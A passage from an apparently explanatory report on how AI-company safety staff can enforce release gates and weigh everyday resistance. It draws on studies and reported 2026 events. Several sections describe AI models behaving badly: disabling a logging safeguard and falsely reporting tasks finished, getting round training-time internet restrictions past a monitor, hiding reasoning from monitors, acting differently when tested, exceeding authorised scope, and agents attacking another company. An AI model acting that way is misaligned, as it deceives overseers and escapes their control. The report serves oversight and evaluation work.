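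Another commenter wrote that Shlegeris "far overestimates the influence and resources" the ten would have. Shah similarly thought that ten safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't achieve much, though ten carefully chosen people might achieve something. One defender of the scenario agreed that some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill. The company might also keep information from them, stop hiring people like them, or move its most important project to a small trusted group.

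The participants argued from experience and intuition, and nobody had data on a real team of this kind. Shlegeris has since become less keen on the approach. In a later Redwood Research post, *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, he still thought it reasonably likely that a few employees using techniques that demand little of the company would reduce the risk by an important amount. But he had come to put relatively more weight on pushing companies to make larger sacrifices for safety. He also warned that the size of the sacrifice is only one influence on what a company will agree to. A company may agree more readily to a more demanding measure if outsiders can understand it and check that the company has adopted it.

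### When unofficial projects pay off

A researcher may be tempted to work on an idea without approval, which management scholars call bootlegging. *Going Underground* (Criscuolo, Salter and ter Wal, 2014) defines it as work on ideas that have no formal support and are often hidden from senior managers, but that the researcher means to benefit the company. Colleagues and sometimes the immediate manager may know about it. It differs from delay or refusal because the researcher does extra work rather than withholding it.

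One study found that researchers who did more bootlegging, meaning research without their organisation's formal support, also tended to be more innovative. It suggested that this was because bootleggers can explore ideas that don't fit any official project and put off judgment until an idea is developed enough to survive it. One senior technologist described making a small amount of a material, showing that it worked, bringing in close colleagues, trying a prototype on consumers, and telling the organisation only when the results looked reasonable.

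Bootlegging was more beneficial in units that were already highly innovative and in units where colleagues did it too. The researchers argue that successful units can more easily tolerate rule-breaking, and that fellow bootleggers help bring a hidden project back into the official process. When the company was making its research procedures more formal, people who increased their bootlegging became less likely to innovate.

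All this evidence comes from one science-led company, which Criscuolo and ter Wal acknowledge may not be typical. The study measured innovation, so it can't show whether hidden projects make products safer. De Jong, Mulhuijzen and Schemmann (2025) also point out in *The nature of underground innovation* that not all hidden projects are meant to benefit the employer.

The finding about formal procedures probably matters most for safety staff, because an AI company that is adding release checks and restricting access to its models resembles the setting in which bootlegging backfired. An undeclared experiment on a powerful model can also be dangerous. If the evaluator secretly gives the model new tools to see which safeguards it will disable, she may cause the kind of incident she is trying to prevent, and colleagues will then have reason to doubt her other results.

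A sensible unofficial project is small, uses only models and data the researcher already has permission to use, and is known to her immediate manager. She might spend two afternoons writing a script that checks whether logging stayed on, then show the training team what it found. She should not run her own tests on restricted weights or take computing time from another project. If her company officially allows time for personal projects, she should use it, though staff may rarely be able to take it in practice. Google largely dropped its policy of giving staff 20% of their time for such projects, reportedly because they were too busy to use it.

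### Whether this work mainly speeds up development

Measures that product teams welcome are the easiest to introduce, but critics raise a serious objection to them. If a safety technique makes the product better, the company would probably have developed it anyway. Developing it earlier brings in customers and money, which the company uses to build more powerful models sooner. Critics often cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it made chatbots far easier to sell.

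Nanda replied that safety work aims to produce a model that does what people want, which customers will pay for. He said that safety work with no prospect of making models more useful is probably bad safety work, apart from things like evaluations, which help in another way. He would judge a project by whether it advances safety more than it advances capabilities in general.

Nanda also denied that the company would have done the same work anyway. Once a problem hurts the product, engineers fix it quickly, usually by adding training examples of the right behaviour. This often works, but he didn't expect it to work for deception. A team that starts early can develop and test other methods before they are urgently needed. His argument is strong when the safety team's method differs from the quick fix, but weak when the team only supplies that fix sooner.

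In a later post, Shlegeris also argued that if a developer shares the employee's concerns and takes risks mainly because a rival is close behind, making it more capable may lead it to spend more on safety, because each further gain in capability is worth less to it. He thought the effect was weaker than it first appears, because advances spread to competitors. In a company like the one with ten worried employees, the leaders could use the entire gain to go faster.

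The disagreement is about time. A project that brings dangerous models two weeks closer takes two weeks from everyone working on safeguards, including people at other organisations. It is worth doing if it speeds up the safeguards by more than two weeks. Nobody can measure either quantity well, and a researcher who enjoys her project will be tempted to guess in its favour.

She can still rule out some projects. Suppose the product team complains that safeguards too often stop the model from finishing its tasks. The evaluator could train the model to find permitted ways round the safeguards, which would please customers but might also make it better at getting past safeguards in general. Or she could train it to stop and report accurately what blocked it. Customers would value that too, because they would know which tasks were unfinished, and the training would directly address the behaviour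 she found. She should choose the second project and test whether the model still reports accurately when nothing suggests that anyone is checking.

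## Keeping safety requirements in force when a release date is near

A safety fix made to one model can be missing from the next. In the logging case, the head of training agreed to remove the model's access to the logging controls, but only for that launch. Six months later, an engineer who never heard about the problem could restore that access by building a new model from an older configuration, without breaking the agreement.

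Safety staff can turn an agreement into a standing requirement, but they then have to keep it in force when a launch is close and a rival has just released something better. Outsiders know about this from companies' published policies and interviews with responsible-AI staff. For frontier developers, they rely mostly on press reports and one former employee's essay.

### From agreement to requirement

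A requirement that outlasts the people who agreed to it usually has five parts.

| Part | What it settles | In the logging case |
|---|---|---|
| Written threshold | Which result counts as a failure | No disabled safeguard in 400 runs of the version that will ship |
| Named owner | Who runs the test and reports the result | Whoever holds the post of head of evaluation |
| Release gate | What happens if there is no pass | The model stays unreleased until the owner records one |
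| Published report | What outsiders learn | The number of runs and failures, and any change to the test since the last model |
| Exception rule | Who may release without a pass, and for how long | The chief executive, in writing, for at most 14 days |

No study has tested these five parts together. The threshold needs the most thought, because a strict one can fail a model that is nearly good enough. If a model disables a safeguard in 0.1% of blocked tasks, it has a 33% chance of failing at least once in 400 runs (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰). Managers who see good models fail a third of the time will start granting exceptions routinely. After a single failure, the evaluators could do another 400 runs and examine closely what went wrong. They should write down this second step before they see any results, because afterwards everyone will know which rule favours the launch.

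A release gate also spares an evaluator who finds a problem from having to request a delay and defend it. The launch waits by default, and the head of product has to request an exception. This only works if the launch needs explicit approval. If the gate is a meeting where models pass unless somebody objects, a model can ship because the meeting ran out of time to discuss it.

The person whose bonus or reputation depends on the launch date should not decide whether to grant an exception. Exceptions should also be easy to count. If a company granted them for four of its last five launches, its requirement is in practice a recommendation.

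### What became routine and what changed products

In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) distinguished whether a safety practice becomes routine from whether it changes the product, two questions that people often confuse. They interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at technology companies or had done so in the previous three years, including software engineers, product and project managers, and researchers.

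On the first question, the interviewees had often succeeded. They made their work routine by building it into the release process, standardising documentation, and writing technical tools that other teams could understand and reuse. They had little formal power and took whatever openings they found. Getting started was haphazard, because they depended on personal relationships and often had no settled arrangement for working with product teams. Earlier research reviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues describes a shortcut called "piggybacking", in which staff add their questions to an existing review, such as the privacy review.

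Products changed much less. The researchers found considerable decoupling, the gap between policy and practice described earlier, even where the new routines were well established. Ethics staff had no authority over the product and depended on support from leaders. They found speculative harms hard to explain, and their goals clashed with those of product teams over features and deadlines. It helped to tell product teams that regulators would expect a change or that the change was a form of quality control, and the ethics work that survived was the part that fit those aims. The paper's title plays on "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can put on the market.

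The logging failure fits both. A bank's auditors will ask about missing records, and a model that falsely reports a task as finished is defective by anyone's standard. But there may be no customer complaint or specific regulation to support a test of whether a model would resist being shut down. So the limit that Ahlawat and colleagues describe probably affects catastrophic-risk staff most, although the study was not about them.

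The interviewees were describing their own work, so the study can't show how many products changed or by how much. Its account matches what happened in privacy, an older field. Ahlawat and colleagues cite the legal scholar Waldman, who found that companies produced extensive privacy documentation and emphasised procedures over specific results, which left consumers weakly protected. Safety staff can guard against this by requiring a specific result. A team has to fix a failing model to satisfy "no disabled safeguard in 400 runs", but it can satisfy "complete a safeguard assessment before launch" even if the result is terrible.

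### What safety frameworks promise

Frontier developers set out their most important requirements in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

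The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted, for each criterion, the best practice that any of the twelve companies had published.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best published practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: thresholds and tolerances | 17% | 39% |

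The gap is widest in governance, where the missing practices require the least new research. Appointing an executive risk officer requires none, yet the median score for having one was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. An employee who wants her company to adopt such a measure can point to a competitor that already has, which makes it harder for managers to call the measure impractical.

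The wording matters as much as the missing items. According to Stelling and colleagues, most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. If an evaluator cites a vaguely worded passage two weeks before launch, her manager can read it as allowing the release.

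These scores rate written frameworks and don't show how carefully a company tests or whether it follows its framework. Scoring also involves judgment, and most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, which rates developers' risk management and whose founder helped write the scheme they used as a benchmark. The scores are low partly because they compare a new field with industries that have had decades to learn.

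Frameworks are gaining legal force. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody has settled what counts as a violation. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. A safety employee can therefore ask the legal team whether skipping a test would breach the company's published policy, and lawyers tend to answer these questions promptly. However, the fines also give companies a reason to promise less in the next version of their framework.

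### How competition weakens requirements

When a rival is ahead, managers are more likely to shorten or narrow a safety test, reclassify the risk, or revise the rule than to propose abolishing the test, which few do.

Testing time is usually cut first, because testing is the last step before a fixed launch date. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported complaints from OpenAI employees that the company had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some OpenAI staff and outside testers now had only days for evaluations, compared with several months for earlier models. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had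 made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

Better software might finish in an afternoon a test that took a month in 2023, so the number of days is a poor measure of thoroughness. Automation saves more time on known problems than on unexpected ones. Evaluators should record what each shortened test leaves out, including runs, tasks, and hours of skilled people trying to make the model misbehave.

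A company can also skip the procedure. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, a digest of a 2025 Atlantic article based on more than 90 interviews, mentions that before OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman in 2023, the directors learned of a breach of the company's Deployment Safety Board protocols. They felt that Altman had not been forthcoming about this and other matters. The case suggests that whoever runs a safety review needs a way to tell the board directly when someone bypasses it.

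Cuts to the scope of testing are less visible. A team may test in English only, leave out the tools that customers will connect to the model, or test an earlier version than the one it ships. The Financial Times also reported criticism of OpenAI for testing earlier versions, which OpenAI said were essentially the same as the released ones. An evaluator can guard against this by stating in the threshold that the tested version must be the released one, and by listing any later changes beside the result.

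Reclassification moves a risk to a category with weaker requirements. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and left it to other company policies. Such a change can be reasonable, because a framework that covers every risk can't handle each one well. The timing is a clue to the motive. A company that reclassifies a risk between launches and explains why is probably correcting its framework, but if the change comes a week after a model failed the relevant test, the failure is a more likely reason.

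Finally, a company can rewrite the rule itself. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over successive versions without a clear justification. Outsiders could not easily tell whether a revision was sensible or a retreat from the commitment, because companies did not publish change logs with reasons. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors. For example, OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, on conditions that included saying so publicly.

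Relative standards can loosen considerably even if everyone obeys them. Suppose two companies each allow their next model to be 10% riskier than the other's latest. After eight releases, the permitted risk has more than doubled (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). Safety staff can prevent this by asking for an absolute limit alongside the relative one. The limit could be generous, as long as it doesn't change when a rival releases a riskier model.

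### Rules and releases in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the best-known written commitment to stop until the company replaced it with a rewritten version on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

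A serious argument for the change is that if one developer stops while others continue, the most dangerous models will still be built, and the company that cared enough to stop will have less say in how. But a pledge that applies only when the company is well ahead offers no protection in a close race, when pressure to cut corners is greatest. Employees also lose leverage, because when an evaluator asks whether the safeguards are adequate, her manager can now answer that the pledge doesn't apply because a competitor is only three months behind.

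On 28 September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal tests, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, reportedly said that the model had done poorly on alignment tests and shown more deception. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, also reported that the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models in the same period, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

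The episode shows that a frontier developer will sometimes give up a planned flagship release after bad test results, though not that quiet persuasion by staff contributed to the decision. OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny because its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July and it had since disclosed further misbehaviour. It also released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day, which may have made it easier to hold Astra back. Safety staff elsewhere can still cite the case as a precedent when an executive tells them that no serious competitor would cancel a launch over a test.

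Two months later, some employees thought that stopping releases was no longer enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article of 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, they described arguments inside both companies over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the problems could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Some employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

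OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's told Axios that a model could be dangerous even if only the company's own staff used it, and that Anthropic might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised after the company's stock market debut not to speed up training or deployment without enough confidence in safety and human control.

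Two dozen unnamed sources are enough to establish that a dispute exists but not what most employees think, especially since alarmed people are more likely to talk to a reporter. The sources' technical concerns are easier to assess, and two of them are directly relevant to release gates.

A safety gate at release comes too late if the danger begins during internal use, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic concedes this in its reply. A developer facing this risk needs earlier gates, before employees get access and before a large training run begins. Each should have its own threshold and owner.

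Second, the sources said that some internal models hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Researchers also report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. If a model recognises 80% of its test runs and behaves well in all of those, only 80 of 400 clean runs show how it acts when it thinks nobody is checking. The 95% upper limit on its failure rate in those conditions is about 3.75% (3/80), five times the 0.75% that evaluators would report from all 400 runs. A threshold for these models should state how the evaluators checked that the model believed the test was real work.

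Some leaders have proposed limits for the whole industry, which would address competition more directly than any single company's rule can. Two days before the Axios article, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in an essay for "common limits", with progress beyond them depending on how well developers understand their models' behaviour. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous They Can't Control* (2026) quotes Altman publicly backing the essay. With common limits, safety staff would no longer face the argument that a rival will go ahead anyway. Until companies agree on the limits and on who checks them, however, the limits can't delay a launch.

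### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports on 12 frontier launches. He resigned after three and a half years at the company and explained why in an Atlantic essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, published on 3 October 2026.

Robinson wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", and that the problem went deeper than particular rules or laws. In passages that the newsletter thezvi reproduces, he said that as far as he knew he had never met a colleague with experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wanted developers to hire such people and to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one mistake could not cause a disaster. He also wanted new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching,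 and he wanted it before companies build much more capable systems.

He mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. In one of his examples, a model got round restrictions on internet access during training. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model off automatically as it should have, according to Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026). Safety staff responsible for a release check should therefore test the check as well as the model, for instance by submitting a version that ought to fail and seeing whether it is blocked.

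Robinson said he could have stayed and fought for changes in staffing and culture. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* recounts that he and his colleagues were always absorbed in the current project, and that he concluded some of the pressure for safety had to come from outside. The constant project work is a practical obstacle as much as a cultural one. If a company launches a major model every two months and each takes 25 days of testing and repair, the evaluators have about five weeks left between launches, and reports and fixes will fill most of that time. A manager who wants better release checks has to free somebody from the next launch to build them.

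Former colleagues took the essay seriously. Joshua Achiam, who had overlapped with Robinson at OpenAI, called him sober and thoughtful and said he had not arrived with fixed opinions about existential risk. Achiam agreed that AI had not adopted enough professional safety engineering from other fields. He added that practices that had worked a year earlier were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents.

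Miles Brundage, another former OpenAI employee, regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" told him not to regret it. Roon thought the approach had been a great success, and that if models had now become too dangerous to scale much further, the company had learned this through iterative deployment. Brundage then narrowed his complaint. He said companies should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way, but that they also ship products with known flaws, which speeds up releases without speeding up learning.

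That distinction would work well in an exception rule. A manager who wants to release a model despite an open question should have to say what the company would learn from the release that it would not learn from more testing. In the logging case, the evaluators already know that the model disables the log. They would learn from a release how often customers notice, but that knowledge is hardly worth the harm.

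OpenAI responded that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. It could cite the Astra release, which it had cancelled a few days earlier. Robinson had hired a public relations firm to handle the attention, though he said the decision to speak was his alone. The essay is one person's account, and people who stayed at OpenAI may judge its culture differently. Still, he saw more closely than most what the framework and the reports achieved, and he had no obvious reason to play down his own work.

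Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, thought the culture Robinson wanted would still fall short for systems more intelligent than people. He agreed that rules fail without a strong safety culture, because people determined to get round a rule can always find a way. He is probably right about determined people, but most of the weakening described above looks more like the result of hurry, and a rule with a default, an owner and a list of exceptions does slow down people who are merely in a hurry. Employees can also check whether the company follows such a rule. For example, an evaluator can count how many tests her company cut short last year, even though she can't measure its culture.

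### Twenty-one days to launch

Suppose the developer in the logging case plans to release its next model in 21 days. The evaluators need 12 days to test whether it disables any safeguards. If they find a fault, engineers need five days to repair it, and the evaluators need eight more to retest. These figures are invented.

If the model passes the first time, the team finishes on day 12 with nine days to spare. If it fails, the work takes 12 + 5 + 8 = 25 days, four more than the company has. The launch date is therefore realistic only if the tests find nothing. The evaluators know this on day 1 and should say so then. If they wait for a failure on day 12, the sales team may have already announced the date, and the safety team will look like it is causing trouble at the last minute, even though the plan was short of time from the start.

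On day 1, safety staff can ask for a conditional delay, in which the launch moves to day 25 only if the tests find a fault. At $1.5 million a week, the four-day delay would cost about $860,000. If the evaluators put the chance of a fault at 40%, the expected cost is about $340,000. An executive will also find it easier to agree to a delay that may never happen.

Before asking for a delay, safety staff should look for other ways to save time. If the retest takes eight days because four evaluators can read only 50 runs a day between them, borrowing four trained colleagues would cut it to four days. That would use 16 working days of the colleagues' time, or $32,000 at $2,000 a day, and the launch date could stay the same. More readers won't help if the runs themselves are slow.

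Now suppose no one is free to help, nobody agreed to a conditional delay, and on day 12 the tests show the model switching off a safeguard in 1.5% of blocked tasks. The engineers finish the repair on day 17. By day 21 the evaluators will have completed 200 of the retest's 400 runs. They could ask for a delay, a smaller release or a recorded exception. The last column assumes that the repair did nothing and that full release would bring 10,000 blocked tasks a day, as forecast earlier.

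| Request | What happens on day 21 | Cost of delay | Failures by day 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-day delay | Nobody gets the model until all 400 runs are clean | About $860,000 | None |
| Smaller release | 5% of customers get it, and the rest wait for the full retest | Part of that | About 30 |
| Recorded exception | Every customer gets it, and the retest continues | None | About 600 |

The risk of the last two options depends on how strongly 200 clean runs indicate that the repair worked. If the repair did nothing, the model would have about a 5% chance of getting through 200 runs without a failure (0.985²⁰⁰). If the repair halved the failure rate, the chance would be about 22%. With 400 runs, these chances fall to 0.2% and 5%. Half a retest would therefore usually catch a useless repair, but the model could easily pass it after a partial one.

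The smaller release is usually the best request if a fault causes limited, reversible harm, as when a log is missing but staff can rebuild it from other records. It lets the head of product keep the announced date and exposes only a twentieth of the customers to the fault. The evaluators should make sure that wider access depends on the test result, because otherwise day 25 will become another deadline that nobody wants to miss.

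A smaller release makes much less sense if a single failure could be catastrophic. Cutting the possible failures from 600 to 30 still leaves too many, and a thief or an attacker may be among the first customers. In that case the evaluators should ask for the delay and say plainly that four days may not be enough. If the retest fails on day 25, another repair and retest will take 13 more days and move the launch to day 38.

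The recorded exception is the weakest of the three, but it is much better than an unrecorded one. Evaluators should offer it when the executive has already decided to launch, and the harm is small enough that they can accept losing the argument. It might read:

> The release requirement is that no safeguard is disabled in 400 runs. By day 21 the evaluators had completed 200 runs without a failure. The chief executive approves release to all customers until day 25 while the evaluators complete the other 200. If any run fails, the head of product will withdraw the model from new tasks within four hours. The published safety report will state that the retest was incomplete at launch.

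Some executives will refuse to sign because launching four days sooner isn't worth having their name on the page, and the evaluators will get their delay. If the executive won't sign but orders the launch anyway, the gate has failed. The evaluators should record who gave the order and when, keep that record in the company's own system, and report it through whatever route the safety framework provides. They should also finish the retest, since a failure on day 23 would still be a reason to withdraw the model.

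## Everyday resistance and its limits

An executive who orders a launch before the retest ends still needs engineers to carry it out. They can comply promptly, ask for the order in writing, refuse, or quietly take their time. Everyday resistance, a term Scott used for peasants' foot-dragging, covers only small, undeclared acts. Safety staff usually have more open ways to withhold cooperation, and most of the ethical questions depend on whether the manager knows they are withholding it.

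### Five ways to withhold cooperation

| Form | In the logging case | What the manager can see |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a decision in writing | The evaluator asks the head of product to confirm by email that the model will ship before the retest ends | Everything |
| Insisting on the full procedure | She won't record a pass until all 400 runs are complete | Everything, except perhaps her motive |
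| Declining an assignment | She tells her manager she won't restore the model's access to the logging controls | Everything |
| Giving a task low priority | She puts the work behind three other tasks | The order of her tasks, if she shares it |
| Silent delay | She lets the work run late and doesn't say why | Only that the work is late |

The forms are listed roughly from least to most risky, though this order is a judgement, not a research finding. Someone who openly refuses can lose her job the next day, while someone who silently delays may never face consequences. Silent delay still comes last, as the most risky, because a manager who discovers it may stop believing her colleagues too.

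An employee can easily defend insisting on the full procedure when the procedure is her job. The technology and media workers interviewed for *Organizational Culture as Material for Resistance*, a 2026 conference paper, similarly cited their industry's norms to justify protest. But if the evaluator accepts shortcuts for launches she likes and demands all 400 runs for those she dislikes, she is using the rule as cover for her preferences, and her colleagues will soon notice.

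Employees can give a task low priority openly or covertly. They have some say over the order of their work, and the 40 developers interviewed for *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023) had some authority to intervene in systems for ethical reasons. An engineer uses that discretion openly if she tells her manager that a task is fourth on her list and explains why. If she says nothing and hopes nobody asks, she is relying on concealment.

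Concealment is also hard to keep up without lying, because sooner or later the manager will ask the staff member why her work is late.

Sabotage, falsifying results and bypassing security controls are not forms of everyday resistance, even when the motive is the same. People who rely on a test result or a security control can't protect themselves if they don't know someone has tampered with it. A false result can also hide a danger that nobody was looking for. An employee who pretends to have finished a task does what the model did when it switched off the log and reported success.

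### What software engineers do about their concerns

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever felt ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, and what they did about those concerns. Their survey drew 115 responses between May and August 2022, and 21 of the respondents also gave interviews.

Refusing the work was a common response, and some people hid their refusal. One respondent, asked by their employer to build a system to get past spam filters, deliberately built it badly. Another only pretended to do the task. Both went beyond working slowly and deceived their employers. Widder and colleagues found that people put in less effort when they felt powerless to change anything, and that many of them were also looking for another job. Hidden resistance may therefore often be a step towards leaving. The researchers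 don't describe any product that improved because someone worked slowly on it.

Open refusals had mixed results. An engineer refused to do a rushed update to hospital software because he thought it would endanger patients, and he told his manager to write him up or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether it needed the update. Another engineer objected to a feature that could wrongly deny people insurance and proposed a fix. The client didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

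Some people asked to move to another project, which was easier for senior staff and at companies with plenty of other work. One company's policy let anyone opt out of software projects for military use. Under a policy like that, an employee can refuse without having to convince anyone that the project is wrong.

A machine-learning researcher changed his project without refusing to work on it. He was worried about a system that would identify people from their faces, so he argued that his understaffed team should build an easier one that checks whether two pictures show the same person. Management agreed. The staffing problem was real, so he didn't have to invent an excuse, but his managers may never have learned how much he worried about surveillance. They could propose the original system again once they hire more people.

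Engineers who objected to a bug could sometimes get it fixed, but those who objected to a whole product or to their company's business had few options besides leaving. Money and immigration status limited what engineers could risk. A friendly boss could also make it harder to object, and one interviewee found it easier to press his concerns when he worked remotely and felt less attached to his manager.

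People chose to answer the survey because they had concerns, so it can't show how common any response is. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on another survey, in which researchers in Oslo questioned 421 developers. More than half regretted the social impact of a project they had worked on for their current employer. Yet most said they would turn a blind eye if their work put them in a compromising position, so resistance of any kind is probably the exception.

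### Soft resistance among designers

User-experience (UX) professionals study how people use a product and design the parts that users see. For *Values by Design Imaginaries*, Wong (2020) interviewed 12 of these professionals, most at large technology companies, and observed meetups in the San Francisco Bay Area. He chose people who already thought about the social effects of their work. Because the industry is secretive, he could not watch them at work.

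Wong's 2021 article, *Tactics of Soft Resistance in User Experience Professionals' Values Work*, sorts UX professionals' tactics by three goals: making room for UX expertise on social values, getting colleagues to see those values as relevant, and changing how the company deals with them. Wong called the resistance soft because it was partial and relied on the industry's own ways of thinking. For instance, one researcher recorded postponed ethical problems in her company's bug-tracking software so that she could raise them again later, an idea her manager liked.

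Managers can see most of these tactics, even if they can't see the motive. A designer working on a screen for supervisors explored a version showing that workers who get breaks perform better. She also imagined adding features to help workers unionize, disguised as team collaboration tools. Both were only ideas when Wong spoke to her, but they differ ethically. Supervisors could judge the figures on breaks for themselves, whereas the disguised features would work only if her own managers misunderstood what they were approving.

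Teams with open authority did not always keep it. At one company, an accessibility team could block releases that people with disabilities would struggle to use. Colleagues resented the "accessibility police", and the company reduced the team to giving advice that product teams could ignore. Wong attributed this partly to the team's failure to manage its relationships and appear helpful, though product teams might resent anyone who can stop a release, however pleasant they are. Safety staff who insist on a procedure should therefore make sure that senior managers still support it.

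Two employees at the same company objected to helping a client they believed was involved in harming migrant families at the US border. The client wanted its software made more accessible, and some colleagues replied that refusing would hurt workers with disabilities. A senior executive's answer amounted to "do your job". Management then hired a contractor to do the work. One of the two employees was relieved that she didn't have to do it, but frustrated that the company never addressed the harm.

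Safety procedures often can't help in a dispute over which clients to accept. Stack Overflow's *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (2022) points out that companies tend to apply ethical principles while engineers build a system, long after someone senior has chosen the client. Ethics staff seldom have the power to turn the client away.

### When employees undermine a strategy

Resistance can matter more when many employees share it. *Difficult Decoupling* (Turco, 2012) is an ethnographic study of Motherhood, Inc., which offered support and services to new mothers. The public accepted the organisation's attempt to turn this support into a business, but the attempt still failed. Turco argued that such a business needs decoupling, a gap between policy and practice, to succeed, but that this gap can make employees harder to win over, and their resistance can then undermine the project.

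A frontier developer could face something similar. A published safety framework may satisfy customers, but the engineers can see whether anyone follows it. If many of them joined because of the company's promises about safety, the company could lose their cooperation by breaking those promises. But Turco studied a single organisation in a very different business, and an AI company can offer its engineers far more money to stay and cooperate.

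### Public servants who work against their superiors

Rosemary O'Leary, a scholar of public administration, has documented covert resistance in government, which she calls guerrilla government. Her book *The Ethics of Dissent* concerns public employees who act covertly because they aren't free to voice disagreement, according to Nextgov's *Leaders urged to manage dissent* (2006). The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2010) recounts that when O'Leary was a manager at a state environmental agency, one of her employees leaked data and worked secretly with environmental groups, and her boss told her to fire him.

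Some of her cases had large effects. Chiune Sugihara, a Japanese diplomat in Lithuania during the Second World War, secretly signed an estimated 10,000 visas for Jewish refugees. Four scientists from federal and Nevada state agencies got Congress to pass a bill that secured water for the state's wetlands, although their superiors had testified against it. Mark Felt, the second-highest official at the FBI, leaked reporters information that helped bring down President Nixon.

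These cases are poor evidence of how well covert resistance usually works, because people remember the ones that succeeded or caused a scandal. Most also involved outsiders, such as reporters or legislators, so they go beyond quiet influence. A group of scientists at the Environmental Protection Agency's Seattle office comes closer to what safety staff might do. Under President Reagan, they agreed on a strategy without telling his political appointees and did not carry out orders they disagreed with.

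O'Leary does not treat her subjects as heroes. Some acted to save lives, while others slowed down a permit out of spite, and a manager may not be able to tell the difference. She also warns that covert resisters may not understand the wider situation and that nobody regulates them.

O'Leary proposed questions for judging whether covert action is justified. Is the employee right about the facts? Is the feared damage immediate, permanent and irreversible? Is the employee acting within the law, and have they tried every reasonable alternative? Would acting openly be more ethical? She did not turn the answers into a formula, partly because public servants have many obligations and no agreed way to rank them.

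Losing a log that staff can rebuild from other records would fail her test of irreversible damage. The theft of a dangerous model might pass it, but an evaluator who feared a theft would still have to explain why they couldn't tell the head of security. Few cases at an AI company are likely to pass all these tests, because someone with enough evidence to justify a secret delay usually has enough to justify an open objection.

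### What nobody knows about frontier developers

There is very little direct evidence of everyday resistance by safety staff at frontier developers. Neither Turco nor O'Leary studied AI companies. Wong's interviewees were mostly UX staff. Only one of Widder and colleagues' interviewees worked at a big technology company at the time, and he didn't discuss any concerns about the company. This research doesn't show whether such resistance is rare at frontier developers or just well hidden.

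Well-concealed resistance leaves almost no evidence to study. Suppose 30% of a company's engineering tasks run late for ordinary reasons and employees deliberately delay another 2%. One late task in sixteen is an act of resistance, but a researcher with the company's full schedule couldn't tell which. Employees who resist have good reason not to say so, and those who do talk may describe ordinary procrastination as principled resistance.

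O'Leary spent a year learning how other researchers had studied hidden groups, including drug dealers and people who steal from their employers. She then combined observation, interviews, surveys and published sources. Confidentiality agreements would hinder most of these methods at an AI company.

### Whether undeclared resistance is justified

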